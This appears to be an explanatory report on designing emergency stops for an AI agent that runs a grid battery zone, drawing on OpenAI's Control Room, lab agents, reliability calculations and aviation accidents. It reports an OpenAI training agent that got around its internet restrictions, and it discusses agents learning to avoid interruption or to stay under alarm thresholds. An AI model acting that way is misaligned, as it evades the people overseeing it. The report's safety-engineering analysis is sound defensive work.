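When a researcher launches a job, its code registers with Control Room, which links the job to an approved safety case and returns a job identifier, according to ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026). The code attaches this identifier to every request it sends to an inference engine, the software that runs the model. Before answering, the engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, the check fails and the engine rejects the request. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier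 experimento con sus modelos* adds that this applies to every engine and every model the job tries to use.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI considered the code for researchers' jobs a poor place for a critical safeguard because researchers write it themselves and change it often. The inference engines run far fewer versions of their code, and every request has to pass through an engine, so the stop works even if a job's own code is broken. The engines have the same role as the command gateway in the battery zone. OpenAI must also ensure that nobody sets up a route around them, and Diario TI reports that the company continuously sweeps its systems to check what people launch.

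The 35-second delay comes from a permissions cache. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI as saying that the cache helps the system handle the volume of requests, and that the company is trying to reduce the delay to zero. An engine presumably reuses a recent approval for a short time, so it can continue to serve a stopped job until that approval expires. The battery zone doesn't need a cache, because its gateway handles an average of only 50 setpoints a second and can check the permission for each one.

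If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, the engines deny all requests until it works again. For OpenAI, this wastes some computing time. In the battery zone, refusing every command is safe only if the fallback state takes over.

Stopping a model's output also does not cancel the commands it has already issued. ETV Bharat notes that the job's code keeps running after the stop. If the battery agent's slow planner were a language model that planned 15 minutes ahead, and Control Room cut it off just after it finished a plan, the fast routine could still send 225 rounds of setpoints, or 45,000 in total. Blocking the model is a useful second barrier because it stops the agent from making new plans, but the zone still needs a block between the agent and the batteries.

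In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Diario TI reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically, as OpenAI had expected it to, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company as saying that this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Control Room provides a reliable way to carry out a decision to stop, but it cannot settle who should make that decision.

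The 35-second limit is also OpenAI's own figure. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the company has not published independent test results or said how often it has used the system.

### A laboratory stop that lets the running job finish

A chemistry laboratory in Toronto has an emergency stop for an agent that controls physical equipment. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses which samples an instrument should analyse. A researcher approves the samples, the method and the maximum number of injections, each of which starts the analysis of one sample. The agent can then work alone. In one experiment, it submitted 13 samples during eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher.

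The emergency stop revokes the agent's permission to act, blocks further injections, and prevents new results from waking the agent until a person releases the stop. It does not interrupt an injection that is already running, which is sensible for an instrument that finishes its run within minutes and then waits. The battery zone's fallback follows the same principle.

The instrument can also queue up to 20 runs, and Liu and colleagues do not list clearing the queue among the effects of the emergency stop. If the queued runs continued and each took 15 minutes, as the laboratory's simulator assumes, a full queue would keep the instrument carrying out the agent's choices for five hours. That might waste some samples in a laboratory, but five hours of queued commands could empty the batteries in a grid.

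The laboratory's software checks the emergency stop inside the agent's own process, before a request leaves the server. The language model can't skip this check, but a fault or an intruder in that process could affect both the agent and its stop. A separate service on the instrument's computer enforces the list of approved methods and the queue limit. A grid operator would want the stop check in a separate service like this one, close to the equipment.

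The experiment gives some evidence that such checks work. The agent used its tools 465 times, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests, nine in the agent's process and three at the instrument. But nobody used the emergency stop, so its performance with real equipment is unknown.

The researchers also bypassed their own approval step. About 20 minutes after approving the experiment, one of them wanted to raise the maximum from 20 to 30 injections. The interface could not change an approved experiment, so the new limit went directly into the stored record. Staff at a grid company would probably do the same if the gateway blocked legitimate changes, and staff who can edit the gateway's records directly can also clear the latch.

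### How likely is the stop to fail?

A stop path is idle most of the time, so a fault in it can stay hidden until someone tests it or needs it. Engineers call this risk the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the stop will not work when the operator presses the button.

Suppose hidden faults occur at a constant rate λ, and a proof test every T hours finds and repairs them all. Just after a test, the probability of a hidden fault is close to zero. It then grows steadily to about λT just before the next test, so the average is:

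probability of failure on demand = λT / 2

If the failure rate λ is 2.3 per million hours and the stop is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), the probability that a stop fails is about 0.01. This rate includes only faults that stay hidden and prevent a stop. A broken wire in the button's circuit doesn't count, because it blocks the agent immediately.

Now suppose the zone has two channels, and either can stop the agent. The stop fails only if both have a hidden fault. If the faults are independent, the probability of failure at time t after the test is (λt)², and the average over the year is (λT)²/3, or about 0.00013. This is a third higher than 0.01 squared because both channels are tested on the same day and so are least reliable at the same time.

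The channels are rarely fully independent. If 10 percent of the faults are common-cause failures that disable both, these contribute 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001, to the probability that the stop fails. Independent faults add about 0.00011, which brings the total to about 0.0011. The second channel then reduces the probability of failure by a factor of about 9, instead of the factor of about 75 it would achieve if the channels were fully independent.

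A third identical channel would hardly help, because common-cause failures would disable it too. Making the two channels different would help more. If only 2 percent of the faults affected both, the total probability of both channels failing would fall to about 0.0003.

A component that both channels need can cancel out the benefit of having two. If both send their command to the same gateway, and the gateway has a 0.005 chance of failing to block the agent, the probability of a failed stop is about 0.006, and improving the channels cannot bring it below 0.005. In the battery zone, the second channel could instead open a relay in the cable between the agent's servers and the gateway. No new commands from the agent would then reach the gateway, even if the gateway's software failed to block the agent.

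The formula assumes that components wear out or break at random, but software doesn't fail this way. A programming error is there from the first day, and two copies of the same program share it. A yearly test may miss the error if it appears only under conditions the test doesn't reproduce. The calculated 0.0011 is therefore credible for relays and wiring, but it is little guide to how likely the gateway's program is to fail. This is another reason to keep the blocking function simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

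### Why the manual stop needs its own mechanism

An accident at the Salem nuclear power plant in New Jersey shows how a common-cause failure can defeat a fail-safe design. On 25 February 1983, the plant's protection system signaled an automatic shutdown of the Unit 1 reactor. The power that held the control rods above the core ran through two circuit breakers, and opening either one would have dropped the rods and stopped the reactor. Both breakers failed to open, and the rods dropped only after an operator pressed the manual shutdown control about half a minute later.

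The automatic system removed the voltage from a small device in each breaker, which should then have released the breaker. A lost power supply or a broken wire would also have triggered the device, so the design was fail-safe against electrical faults. But the device's mechanical parts had stuck in both breakers, which investigators blamed on poor maintenance. The breakers were redundant, but they had the same design and had received the same poor maintenance.

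The manual control succeeded because it also sent current to a second coil, which opened the breakers in a different way. The automatic system didn't use that coil. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants with this type of breaker to connect their automatic systems to the second coil as well.

The same breakers had failed to open automatically three days earlier. An operator had ordered a manual shutdown at almost the same moment, so the reactor stopped and the staff did not realise that the automatic system had failed. The battery zone's output is poor evidence of a successful stop for the same reason, since it can look right even when the stop command has failed.

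The accident suggests that a second button in the battery zone adds little if it sends the same message to the same program. The manual means should block the agent by a different mechanism, as the relay in the agent's cable does. The Salem control was not fully separate, because it relied on the same two breakers. If the breakers had jammed, the second coil would not have helped, and the operators would have needed another way to stop the reactor.

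### Keeping attackers out without slowing the operator

The gateway has to verify that a stop command comes from someone authorized to give it, but this takes time. If an operator needs 20 seconds to enter a password and a code, a faulty agent can move the zone's output by another 40 MW in that time.

Operators can prove their identity at the start of the shift rather than when they issue a stop command. The workstation can then sign each stop command cryptographically, which adds only milliseconds. The physical button needs no password if it has its own wire and is in a locked control room, because the lock already restricts who can press it.

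If the digital certificate for a signed stop command expires and nobody renews it, the gateway will reject a genuine order. Giving the agent a permission that expires unless renewed avoids this danger, because a certificate problem also invalidates the renewals and the agent's permission to control lapses.

An attacker might record a valid command and resend it later. A counter in each command lets the gateway recognise and reject the copy. A repeated stop command is a nuisance, but a repeated reset could return control to a faulty agent. The reset should therefore have stricter checks, such as a fresh login and confirmation by a second person. The added delay is acceptable because a restart is rarely urgent.

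Checking can't rule out false stops entirely, because an attacker who can't imitate the operator may still be able to cut the link. The harm a false stop causes depends on the fallback state. If an attacker stopped the agents in ten zones at once, the zones' combined output would fall by only 100 MW per minute after the initial hold, so the operator would have time to transfer the zones to conventional software.

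Attackers can also take control away from the operators. On 23 December 2015, intruders broke into the computer systems of three electricity distribution companies in Ukraine and used the companies' own remote control software to open circuit breakers at one substation after another. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours. Some operators watched the cursor move by itself and could not regain control of their workstations.

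The intruders had also prepared for the response. They damaged the software in devices that linked the control centres to the substations, so operators could no longer control the substations remotely. They interfered with backup power supplies, erased computer files, and flooded a call centre with calls. Technicians had to drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand.

In such an attack, a stop button on the operator's screen would have been useless, and the attackers could have pressed it. A stop that relied on a signal would also have failed once the links were broken. An expiring permission would have ended an agent's control after the links failed, but only if the attackers could not send renewals from a captured workstation. The battery zone's renewals should therefore come from the physical button's circuit, with no connection to the workstations, staff accounts or remote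 access software.

The Ukrainian companies could also rely on people who knew how to switch equipment by hand. Driving to 200 scattered sites would take far longer than the half hour the batteries last, so the fallback sequence stored at each site has to replace those technicians for at least the first few hours.

### Agents that learn from being stopped

Some agents continue to learn while they work, and being stopped can change what they learn. Suppose the operator often stops the battery agent when it discharges quickly in the evening. If the agent earns a reward for useful work, each stop reduces its reward, and it may learn to avoid discharging in the evening even when the grid needs the power. It might also learn to avoid whatever prompts a stop, for example by keeping its output just below the alarm threshold.

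Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Their example is a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying boxes in is more important, so it earns a larger reward. When it rains, a person has to switch the robot off and bring it inside. The robot loses its reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors.

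Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best in a world without interruptions. Q-learning meets this definition because it estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will make the best possible choice afterwards, and interruptions do not change that assumption. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually follows, even if an interruption forced it, so it learns from interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change to Sarsa corrects this.

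The proof requires the agent to keep exploring all its options, so interruptions must sometimes fail to take effect, although the chance of failure can shrink towards zero over time. A grid operator could not accept this condition, because the battery zone's stop has to work every time. The result is therefore more useful for designing an agent's training than for designing the stop path.

It also covers only one agent. El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues extended the idea to groups in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). When a person interrupts one agent, the others may adapt to the change in its behaviour, so the researchers required that interruptions neither prevent the agents from exploring nor alter how they update what they have learned. They showed that agents able to observe one another's actions can meet this requirement if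 they learn in a suitable way. Agents that learn separately generally can't, unless they know when an interruption is happening and discard what they experience during it.

The battery zone could have this problem if a second agent controlled voltage nearby. After a stop, the batteries would follow their fallback sequence for 35 minutes, and the voltage agent might learn to expect that behavior all the time. The gateway can prevent this by notifying other agents of the stop so that they leave that period out of their training data. A simpler solution is to switch off learning while the agents are in service and retrain them later on records that people have checked.

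Neither result applies to an agent that can predict what a stop button does without having been stopped. A language model's training data may have described emergency stops, and its plans could account for the operator's likely reaction from the first day. Changing the learning method cannot remove that information, so the gateway still has to block the agent whatever it has learned.

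## Why operators stop too late, wrongly or not at all

An expiring permission protects the battery zone when the link to the control room fails, but it doesn't help if the link and the stop button both work and the operator doesn't press the button. The zone's time limit assumes that the operator needs 60 seconds to notice a fault, decide and act. Whether 60 seconds is enough depends mostly on how well the operator understands what the agent is doing. Studies of pilots, drivers and plant operators suggest that the operator may not understand this in time.

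### Automation surprise

As airliners gained computers that could fly most of a route, the automation began to surprise pilots by what it did or failed to do. *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) describes these events. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) lists the questions pilots asked about them: what the system was doing, why, what it would do next, and how to make it stop.

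Before anyone is surprised, the crew already has a wrong expectation of what the automation will do. A pilot may have entered a wrong instruction, or the system may have changed its own mode because of a sensor reading. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally noticed the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from their displays. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have begun to descend, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and sometimes too little time remained to recover.

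The same could happen in the battery zone. At 17:00 the operator expects the agent to hold 300 MW until 17:30. But the agent has revised its plan after a new price forecast and will start charging the batteries at 17:20. For 20 minutes the output is what the operator expects, so a screen that shows only the output does not show the change. The operator's 60 seconds begin only at 17:20, when the output starts to fall by 2 MW per second.

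According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. A grid agent meets the first condition by definition. It will often meet the second, because it can put together sequences of actions that nobody wrote down. Designers have the most control over the third, the feedback.

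An agent can also be dangerous without being broken. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, recalls a warning that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in 1950 about literal-minded machines. Such a machine acts correctly for the world its data describes, but the real world is different. For example, if its frequency reading has frozen at 49.9 Hz, the battery agent may keep discharging into a grid that already has too much power, and an operator who looks for a software fault won't find one.

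Human-factors researchers call this kind of automation "wrong, strong and silent". It is strong because it has the authority to act on its own, and silent because it gives people little indication of what it is doing.

Automation can also hide a fault by making up for it, as Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The battery zone has 200 sites rated at 2 MW each, so it needs only 150 of them to produce 300 MW. If sites fail one after another, the agent can raise the output of the others, and the total stays at 300 MW until the 51st failure. An operator who watches only the total would then see a drop of just 2 MW, although more than a quarter of the sites have failed.

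### The hardest work and the least practice

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which in practice means watching the automation and taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than routine control because the process is already behaving oddly, but the operator has had less practice than someone who controls it every day.

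According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator who has only watched a process for a long time may control it like a beginner, making it swing above and below the target instead of bringing it smoothly to the new level with a few adjustments. For instance, an operator in the battery zone orders a reduction from 300 to 200 MW. Five seconds later, output has fallen only to 290 MW because of the ramp limit. A practised operator would wait, but one who is out of practice may think the order was too weak, change the target to 150 MW, and end up 50 MW too low.

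The operator also needs to know the current state of the process, what is likely to happen next and which actions are still available. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over from an agent without warning starts without this knowledge.

Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice if an alarm stops working.

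The operator also cannot check the battery agent's calculations as it makes them, because it works too fast and may weigh more factors than a person can keep in mind. The operator can only judge whether the overall result seems acceptable.

Bainbridge's argument applies more strongly to a takeover than to a stop. To stop the agent, the operator needs a reason to doubt it but doesn't need to know what every battery should do next. After the stop, the zone's fallback sequence runs for 35 minutes, slightly longer than operators took to get a feel for a plant. A good fallback gives the operator time to prepare for the takeover, but it can't make the operator stop the agent sooner.

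Some of the skill may disappear only when staff change. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the early 1980s depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never gain the same knowledge. A grid company that introduces an agent today may likewise get good results for years because its operators still remember how to do the agent's job.

### Five problems behind a bad stop

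An operator who fails to stop an agent in time may have been confused, badly informed, too trusting or simply startled. These problems can occur together, but they have different causes:

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example in the battery zone | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode confusion | The operator is wrong about which mode the agent is in | The operator expects it to follow a schedule, but it is responding to frequency | Late or needless stop |
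| Loss of situation awareness | The operator no longer knows the state of the equipment or the grid | The operator doesn't know that 60 sites are nearly empty | Late stop and poor takeover |
| Overreliance | The operator trusts the agent more than the evidence justifies | The agent reports normal operation while a meter shows an overloaded line | No stop |
| Startle | A sudden, intense signal briefly disrupts thought and movement | Several alarms sound at once and the operator presses the wrong control | Wrong action |
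| Unwarranted intervention | The operator stops an agent that is acting correctly | The agent is replacing power from a failed plant | Needless stop |

Startle and surprise are easy to confuse. A loud alarm can startle even an operator who expects it. A quieter alarm may reduce startle, but it does not explain what the agent is doing, so a silent change of plan can still surprise a calm operator.

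Automation bias is overreliance on an automated system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that people may favour a system's output even when other information contradicts it, which weakens their control over the system. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people don't look at contrary evidence that is easy to find, from a strong form, in which they know about the evidence and follow the system anyway. Placing an independent meter beside the agent's status report could help with the weak form, but it would do little for an operator who has seen the meter and decided to trust the agent instead.

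Some people also hesitate to give up automation they depend on. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation* describes pilots who are fully confident of controlling the aircraft only when all its automation is running, and are therefore reluctant to reduce it even when something goes wrong. According to AVweb's *Automation Erodes Pilot Skills*, preliminary results from a study by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, showed that pilots sometimes hesitated to take manual control in an emergency, and that some were unsure whether to engage or disconnect the autopilot. An operator who has never run the battery zone without the agent may hesitate for the same reason.

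People can also rely too much on the stop mechanism itself, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it expected a training run to stop automatically.

### What experiments have measured

In an early experiment on losing awareness, participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. When the program failed, they took longer to decide than they otherwise would have, and the delay was associated with low situation awareness. How much control the participants had kept made a major difference. The experimenters attributed part of the problem to participants shifting from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

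A later meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted automation as greater if it did more of a given step, or if it chose and carried out actions as well as gathering and analysing information. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and the results. The correlation is 1 if a measure always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no pattern.

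| Measure | Average correlation with more automation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation failed | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 0.049 |

More automation therefore helped while it worked and tended to hurt once it failed. The benefit is much better established than the harm. The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double them, and neither the loss of awareness nor the poorer performance after a failure would then meet the usual 0.05 threshold. The correlations also use ranks, so they can't show how many seconds an operator would lose.

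The harm seemed most likely to appear when automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action. An adviser that proposes ways to relieve an overloaded line has already reached that point, even though the operator still decides. The battery agent is well past it because it both chooses and acts.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes an experiment in which thirty people worked on a simulated control task with different kinds of automation, which failed several times. Automating the execution of decisions helped most under normal conditions, but participants who no longer carried out the actions themselves recovered less well after a failure. Automating the choice between options lowered workload and was associated with better situation awareness, although performance improved only slightly.

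These results don't clearly support a simple rule that choosing is the dangerous step to automate, but they are consistent with Bainbridge's claim that people recover better if they have kept doing the task themselves. That is a problem for the battery zone, where nobody can send the setpoints by hand.

Pilots' reports suggest that confusion about automation is common but usually harmless. Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise* describes Joris Field's survey of 145 airline pilots, who experienced an average of two mode-confusion events a year. At the same rate, a control room with 20 grid operators would have 40 events a year, or almost one a week. Woods and Sarter found that most breakdowns between crews and automation had no serious consequences. A control room could therefore have many such events before one caused a disturbance.

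Accident figures are harder to interpret. Avi-Go reports that a 2013 FAA study found automation-related surprise in 23 percent of accidents, while AVweb says a preliminary FAA study linked reliance on automation to about 60 percent of the accidents it reviewed. Neither figure shows how often automation prevents an accident. In *Aircraft automation and human performance*, Hörhager (2025) analysed 496 incidents reported to a NASA database. The paper notes that accident rates are falling and that pilots mostly value automation, but that automation can add to their workload and reduce their awareness in critical situations.

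Woods and Sarter describe a general pattern in which people need more information, attention and communication as a situation gets worse. An agent that is hard to question or redirect adds to this work just when an operator who may need to stop it has the least time.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had switches that could cut off the automatic stabilizer movement that contributed to the crashes.

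Boeing had added a system called MCAS to the aircraft. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It could act for about 10 seconds, pause for 5 and then act again, for as long as the sensor reading stayed high. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high.

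Before the first crash, airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals and training. An alert meant to warn that the aircraft's two sensors disagreed did not work on about 80 percent of the fleet. MCAS had strong authority over the aircraft but gave the pilots almost no sign that it was causing the movement.

Two switches in the cockpit cut power to the motor that moved the stabilizer. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement and respond within about four seconds. But a faulty sensor also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and the instruments show conflicting speeds and altitudes. Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond with all these warnings active at once. Congressional investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator,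 and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

The day before the Lion Air crash in 2018, a different crew had the same problem on the same aircraft. That crew, which happened to have a third pilot in the cockpit, used the switches and landed safely. The next day's crew did not use them. The captain repeatedly countered MCAS with the electric controls on his column, but it started again each time, and the aircraft crashed after he handed control to the first officer.

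The pilots of the Ethiopian Airlines flight in 2019 knew about MCAS because Boeing and the FAA had issued instructions after the first crash. They switched it off less than a minute after it first acted, but by then the stabilizer had moved a long way. The same switches cut off the pilots' own electric control of the stabilizer, leaving them with a wheel they had to turn by hand. The aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. The pilots restored the power, which reactivated MCAS, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

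The first crash shows that a stop is of little use to people who can't tell when they need it. The second shows that recognising the need may not be enough, because the switches ended the automation's authority but left the stabilizer in a dangerous position and did not automatically return it to a safe one. The battery zone would have the same weakness if stopping the agent also blocked the operator's setpoints, so that the operator could adjust the batteries only by restoring the agent's authority.

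The four-second assumption also made the design seem safer than it was. A similar error in the battery zone would be serious. If the agent wrongly cuts output by 2 MW per second and the operator takes three minutes instead of one to send the stop command, the zone will already have gone from supplying 300 MW to drawing 60 MW.

The Lion Air crew of the previous day had shown that recovery was possible, so some people blamed the pilots who crashed. Training and experience do affect who recovers, which gives the argument some force, but it depends on knowledge that those pilots lacked. Woods and Sarter warn that a way out nearly always looks obvious to reviewers who know what was wrong. They also describe designers who respond to such events by saying the system performed as designed. MCAS did respond to its sensor as designed, but a safety analysis also has to include the sensor, the warnings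 and the people.

The same problems appear in other aviation cases. In a 2025 reanalysis of 18 incidents and accidents, summarised by Woods, Rayo and colleagues found that cues were often ambiguous, that too many alerts could hide the important ones, and that crews could be unsure which system controlled what. Automation could also speed up events while the crew was still trying to diagnose them, and it sometimes returned control late and abruptly.

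### From cockpits and cars to control rooms

Car makers face a related problem with conditional automation, in which drivers may do other things as long as they can take over on request. In driving experiments, most people respond to an audible warning within a few seconds. They tend to take longer if they are holding a phone or looking away from the road.

Using these times for the battery zone would be a mistake. The driver gets an explicit request and can see the road as soon as he or she looks up. A grid operator may get no request, because the agent doesn't detect a problem. The operator also can't see the equipment and relies on readings that may be several seconds old. If engineers replaced the assumed 60 seconds with 3, the calculated excursion with a 2-second stop path would fall from 124 to 10 MW, but the zone would be no safer.

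Pilots are a closer comparison, since they train for emergencies and use complex automation. But they look after one aircraft, while a grid operator may oversee many zones and talk to several other companies during a disturbance. The grid operator does have more time than the pilot of a diving aircraft, because a battery zone can usually stay in a sound fallback state for half an hour.

The general pattern transfers best. Weak feedback, lack of practice and excessive trust are likely to delay people in a control room too. Measuring the size of the delay requires tests with grid operators, using the agent and displays they will have.

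Research on AI in grid control rooms has so far focused more on AI that gives advice than on stopping agents. Marot and colleagues rank overreliance and loss of skill among the most damaging risks for control rooms. They explain that less experienced operators have to reason their way through an unfamiliar situation and may focus so narrowly that they miss new information. Experts recognise situations quickly but can overlook the detail that makes this one different. A novice may therefore stop the agent too late, and an expert may see no need to stop it.

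Leyli-abadi and colleagues, working in the European research project AI4REALNET, say that operators need to understand the grid, the AI's abilities and limits, their own strengths and weaknesses, and how their decisions affect those of their colleagues. They argue that TenneT's GridOptions can reduce both overreliance and underreliance, since the operator has to weigh several options instead of accepting or rejecting one. This is a plausible reason to expect better decisions, but it doesn't show how quickly an operator stops an agent that has gone wrong. Marot and colleagues' paper doesn't measure this either, since it sets out a vision for an assistant.

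### Unused buttons and needless stops

People who recognise danger may still not use the stop. Perez reports that two of the riders who passed the man trapped on the Boston escalator in February 2026 briefly pulled at him before moving on. They evidently saw that he needed help, but neither pressed the stop button. The case shows that a person may try to deal with the visible problem directly and never think of stopping the machine causing it, though it can't show what trained staff would do. In the battery zone, an operator might similarly keep correcting individual sites while the agent undoes the corrections.

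Operators can also intervene too readily. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be there during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She connected this with how much skill matters to people's work and status. Operators who want to keep their skills have a reasonable motive to switch off the automation, even when the timing is bad for the plant.

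False alarms are another cause. The reanalysis that Woods summarises found that they could lead crews to take inappropriate action. If the battery agent has one dangerous fault a year and its alarm also sounds once a week for harmless reasons, only 1 alarm in 53 is genuine. An operator who stops the agent at every alarm makes 52 needless stops a year, while one who ignores every alarm is right 98 percent of the time but misses the dangerous fault.

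A needless stop does the most harm when the agent is in the middle of something useful. Suppose a power station fails and the agent starts raising the zone's output from 300 to 380 MW. An operator who hasn't heard about the failure sees an unexplained rise and stops the agent at 340 MW. The fallback holds that level, so the grid gets only 40 of the extra 80 MW. Showing the grid's frequency next to the zone's output would make this mistake less likely.

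### Does training, transparency or less automation help?

One common proposal is to choose an intermediate degree of automation, so that operators stay involved. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, this is expected to keep most of the benefits of automation while preventing the loss of awareness and manual skill, but the few studies of it had mixed results. In the experiment with 30 participants, people who developed options together with the computer performed significantly worse than either people or the computer alone.

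In the battery zone, the operator could choose the total output every 15 minutes and leave the agent to divide it among the sites. This would keep the operator familiar with the most important decision, but the response to changes between those choices would be slower. The operator would get no practice in dividing the power among the sites, so a takeover would still depend on conventional software.

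Greater transparency should help with automation surprise if it lets the operator see what the agent will do next. Explaining the agent's reasoning is less certain to help. Woods cites a study in which AI assistance both helped and harmed performance as problems varied in difficulty, and explanations did not improve how well people and AI performed together. Checking the agent's work also takes time. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which computer help made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too.

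An agent could warn the operator when its confidence is low, which would give the operator time to prepare for some problems. Leyli-abadi and colleagues find this approach in earlier work on grid assistants. But an agent working from frozen measurements may be fully confident and give no warning, so the operator also needs warnings that don't depend on the agent.

Training is the measure most likely to be necessary, but it has limits. Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. She thought they could learn the response to an urgent failure so well that it became almost automatic, which would give them time to think. Pressing a stop button suits this kind of practice because it is a single action. But she wanted a reliable automatic system to respond to faults that develop within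 a few seconds, because practice would not make a person fast enough.

Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore favoured teaching operators general strategies and giving them problems that the trainer understands but the trainee doesn't. She also saw a contradiction in training operators to follow instructions when they are in an automated plant to handle situations the instructions don't cover.

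Training also costs money, and automation can make it look less necessary. Airline training managers told Woods and Sarter that manufacturers were building systems that pilots couldn't learn in the time available. One said the most important thing for pilots to learn was when to switch the automation off. When training methods improved, companies tended to shorten courses instead of producing better pilots.

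Bainbridge expected the most reliable systems to need the most operator training, because their operators get little practice in ordinary work. If the battery agent needs an emergency stop once in five years, and five operators share the shifts equally, each can expect to stop it for real about once in 25 years.

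## Pressing the stop, taking over and restarting

An operator who stops the agent for real once in 25 years won't remember a long procedure. The control therefore has to work with one press, and engineers have to settle the difficult questions before the shift begins.

### ISO 13850 and the stop button

ISO 13850 is the international standard for emergency stops on machines. It may not apply to a grid control room, which is not a machine, but most of its rules suit a stop command. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires a single human action to trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function, without disabling other protection such as fire suppression. It stays in force until a person resets it, and the reset must not start the machine.

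ISO also requires that operators be able to press the button without first considering the effects. In the battery zone, this is reasonable only because stopping the agent holds the output at its present level, so a mistaken press usually does little harm. A button that opened the breakers at all 200 sites would fail the requirement, because the operator would first have to work out whether the grid could lose 300 MW. Disconnection therefore needs a separate control that is a different colour, is placed away from the stop, and takes two deliberate actions to operate.

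According to ISO, an emergency stop supplements other safeguards and must not replace them. Even a good stop button therefore does not justify removing the gateway's rate limits or automatic limit.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), the previous edition, requires a red button, on a yellow background where practicable, at every operator's station unless a risk assessment shows that it is unnecessary. Pressing the button has to force the electrical contacts apart directly, without relying on a spring. This matters in the battery zone, where the agent keeps its permission as long as current flows through the button.

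### Placement and accidental presses

The button should be within reach of the seated operator. At 2 MW per second, a six-second walk lets a faulty agent move the output by another 12 MW, and a confirmation window that takes five seconds to read and click adds 10 MW.

Hiding the stop button to prevent misuse is risky. Perez describes how Washington's transit authority kept quiet about its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. There is even less reason to hide the button in a locked control room, where few pranksters could reach it.

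Accidental presses are more likely, for example if someone drops a binder on the desk. A raised collar around the button protects against this and leaves room for a palm. A hinged lid protects better but adds a second action, which a startled operator may fumble. Under ISO's 2006 edition, protection against accidental pressing should not make the button harder to reach, which favours the collar.

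The same edition warns against confusing active and inactive controls. A control room may have a spare desk or a training simulator with an identical button, and an operator who pressed one of those would believe the agent had stopped. A lamp that lights only while the button can stop a live agent would help, and staff can remove the buttons from unused desks.

### One zone or all zones

Under ISO's default, each emergency stop covers the whole machine. ISO allows separate stops for separate sections if stopping everything could create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. The sections may overlap, but people have to be able to tell which section each stop covers.

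If one operator oversees ten battery zones, each zone could have its own button, labelled with a place name. The buttons could be arranged like the zones on the control room's map. A larger button, set apart from the others, would stop the agents in all ten zones. It should need only one press, because a fault in shared software is the most urgent reason to use it.

The all-zones button is also the right choice when the operator isn't sure which agent is at fault. Suppose a needless stop costs €20,000 per zone. If one agent is about to cause a loss of €10 million, and the operator is 95 percent sure which one, stopping only that agent leaves a 5 percent chance of the full loss, or an expected loss of €500,000. Stopping the other nine agents as well costs €180,000.

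### What the screen should show

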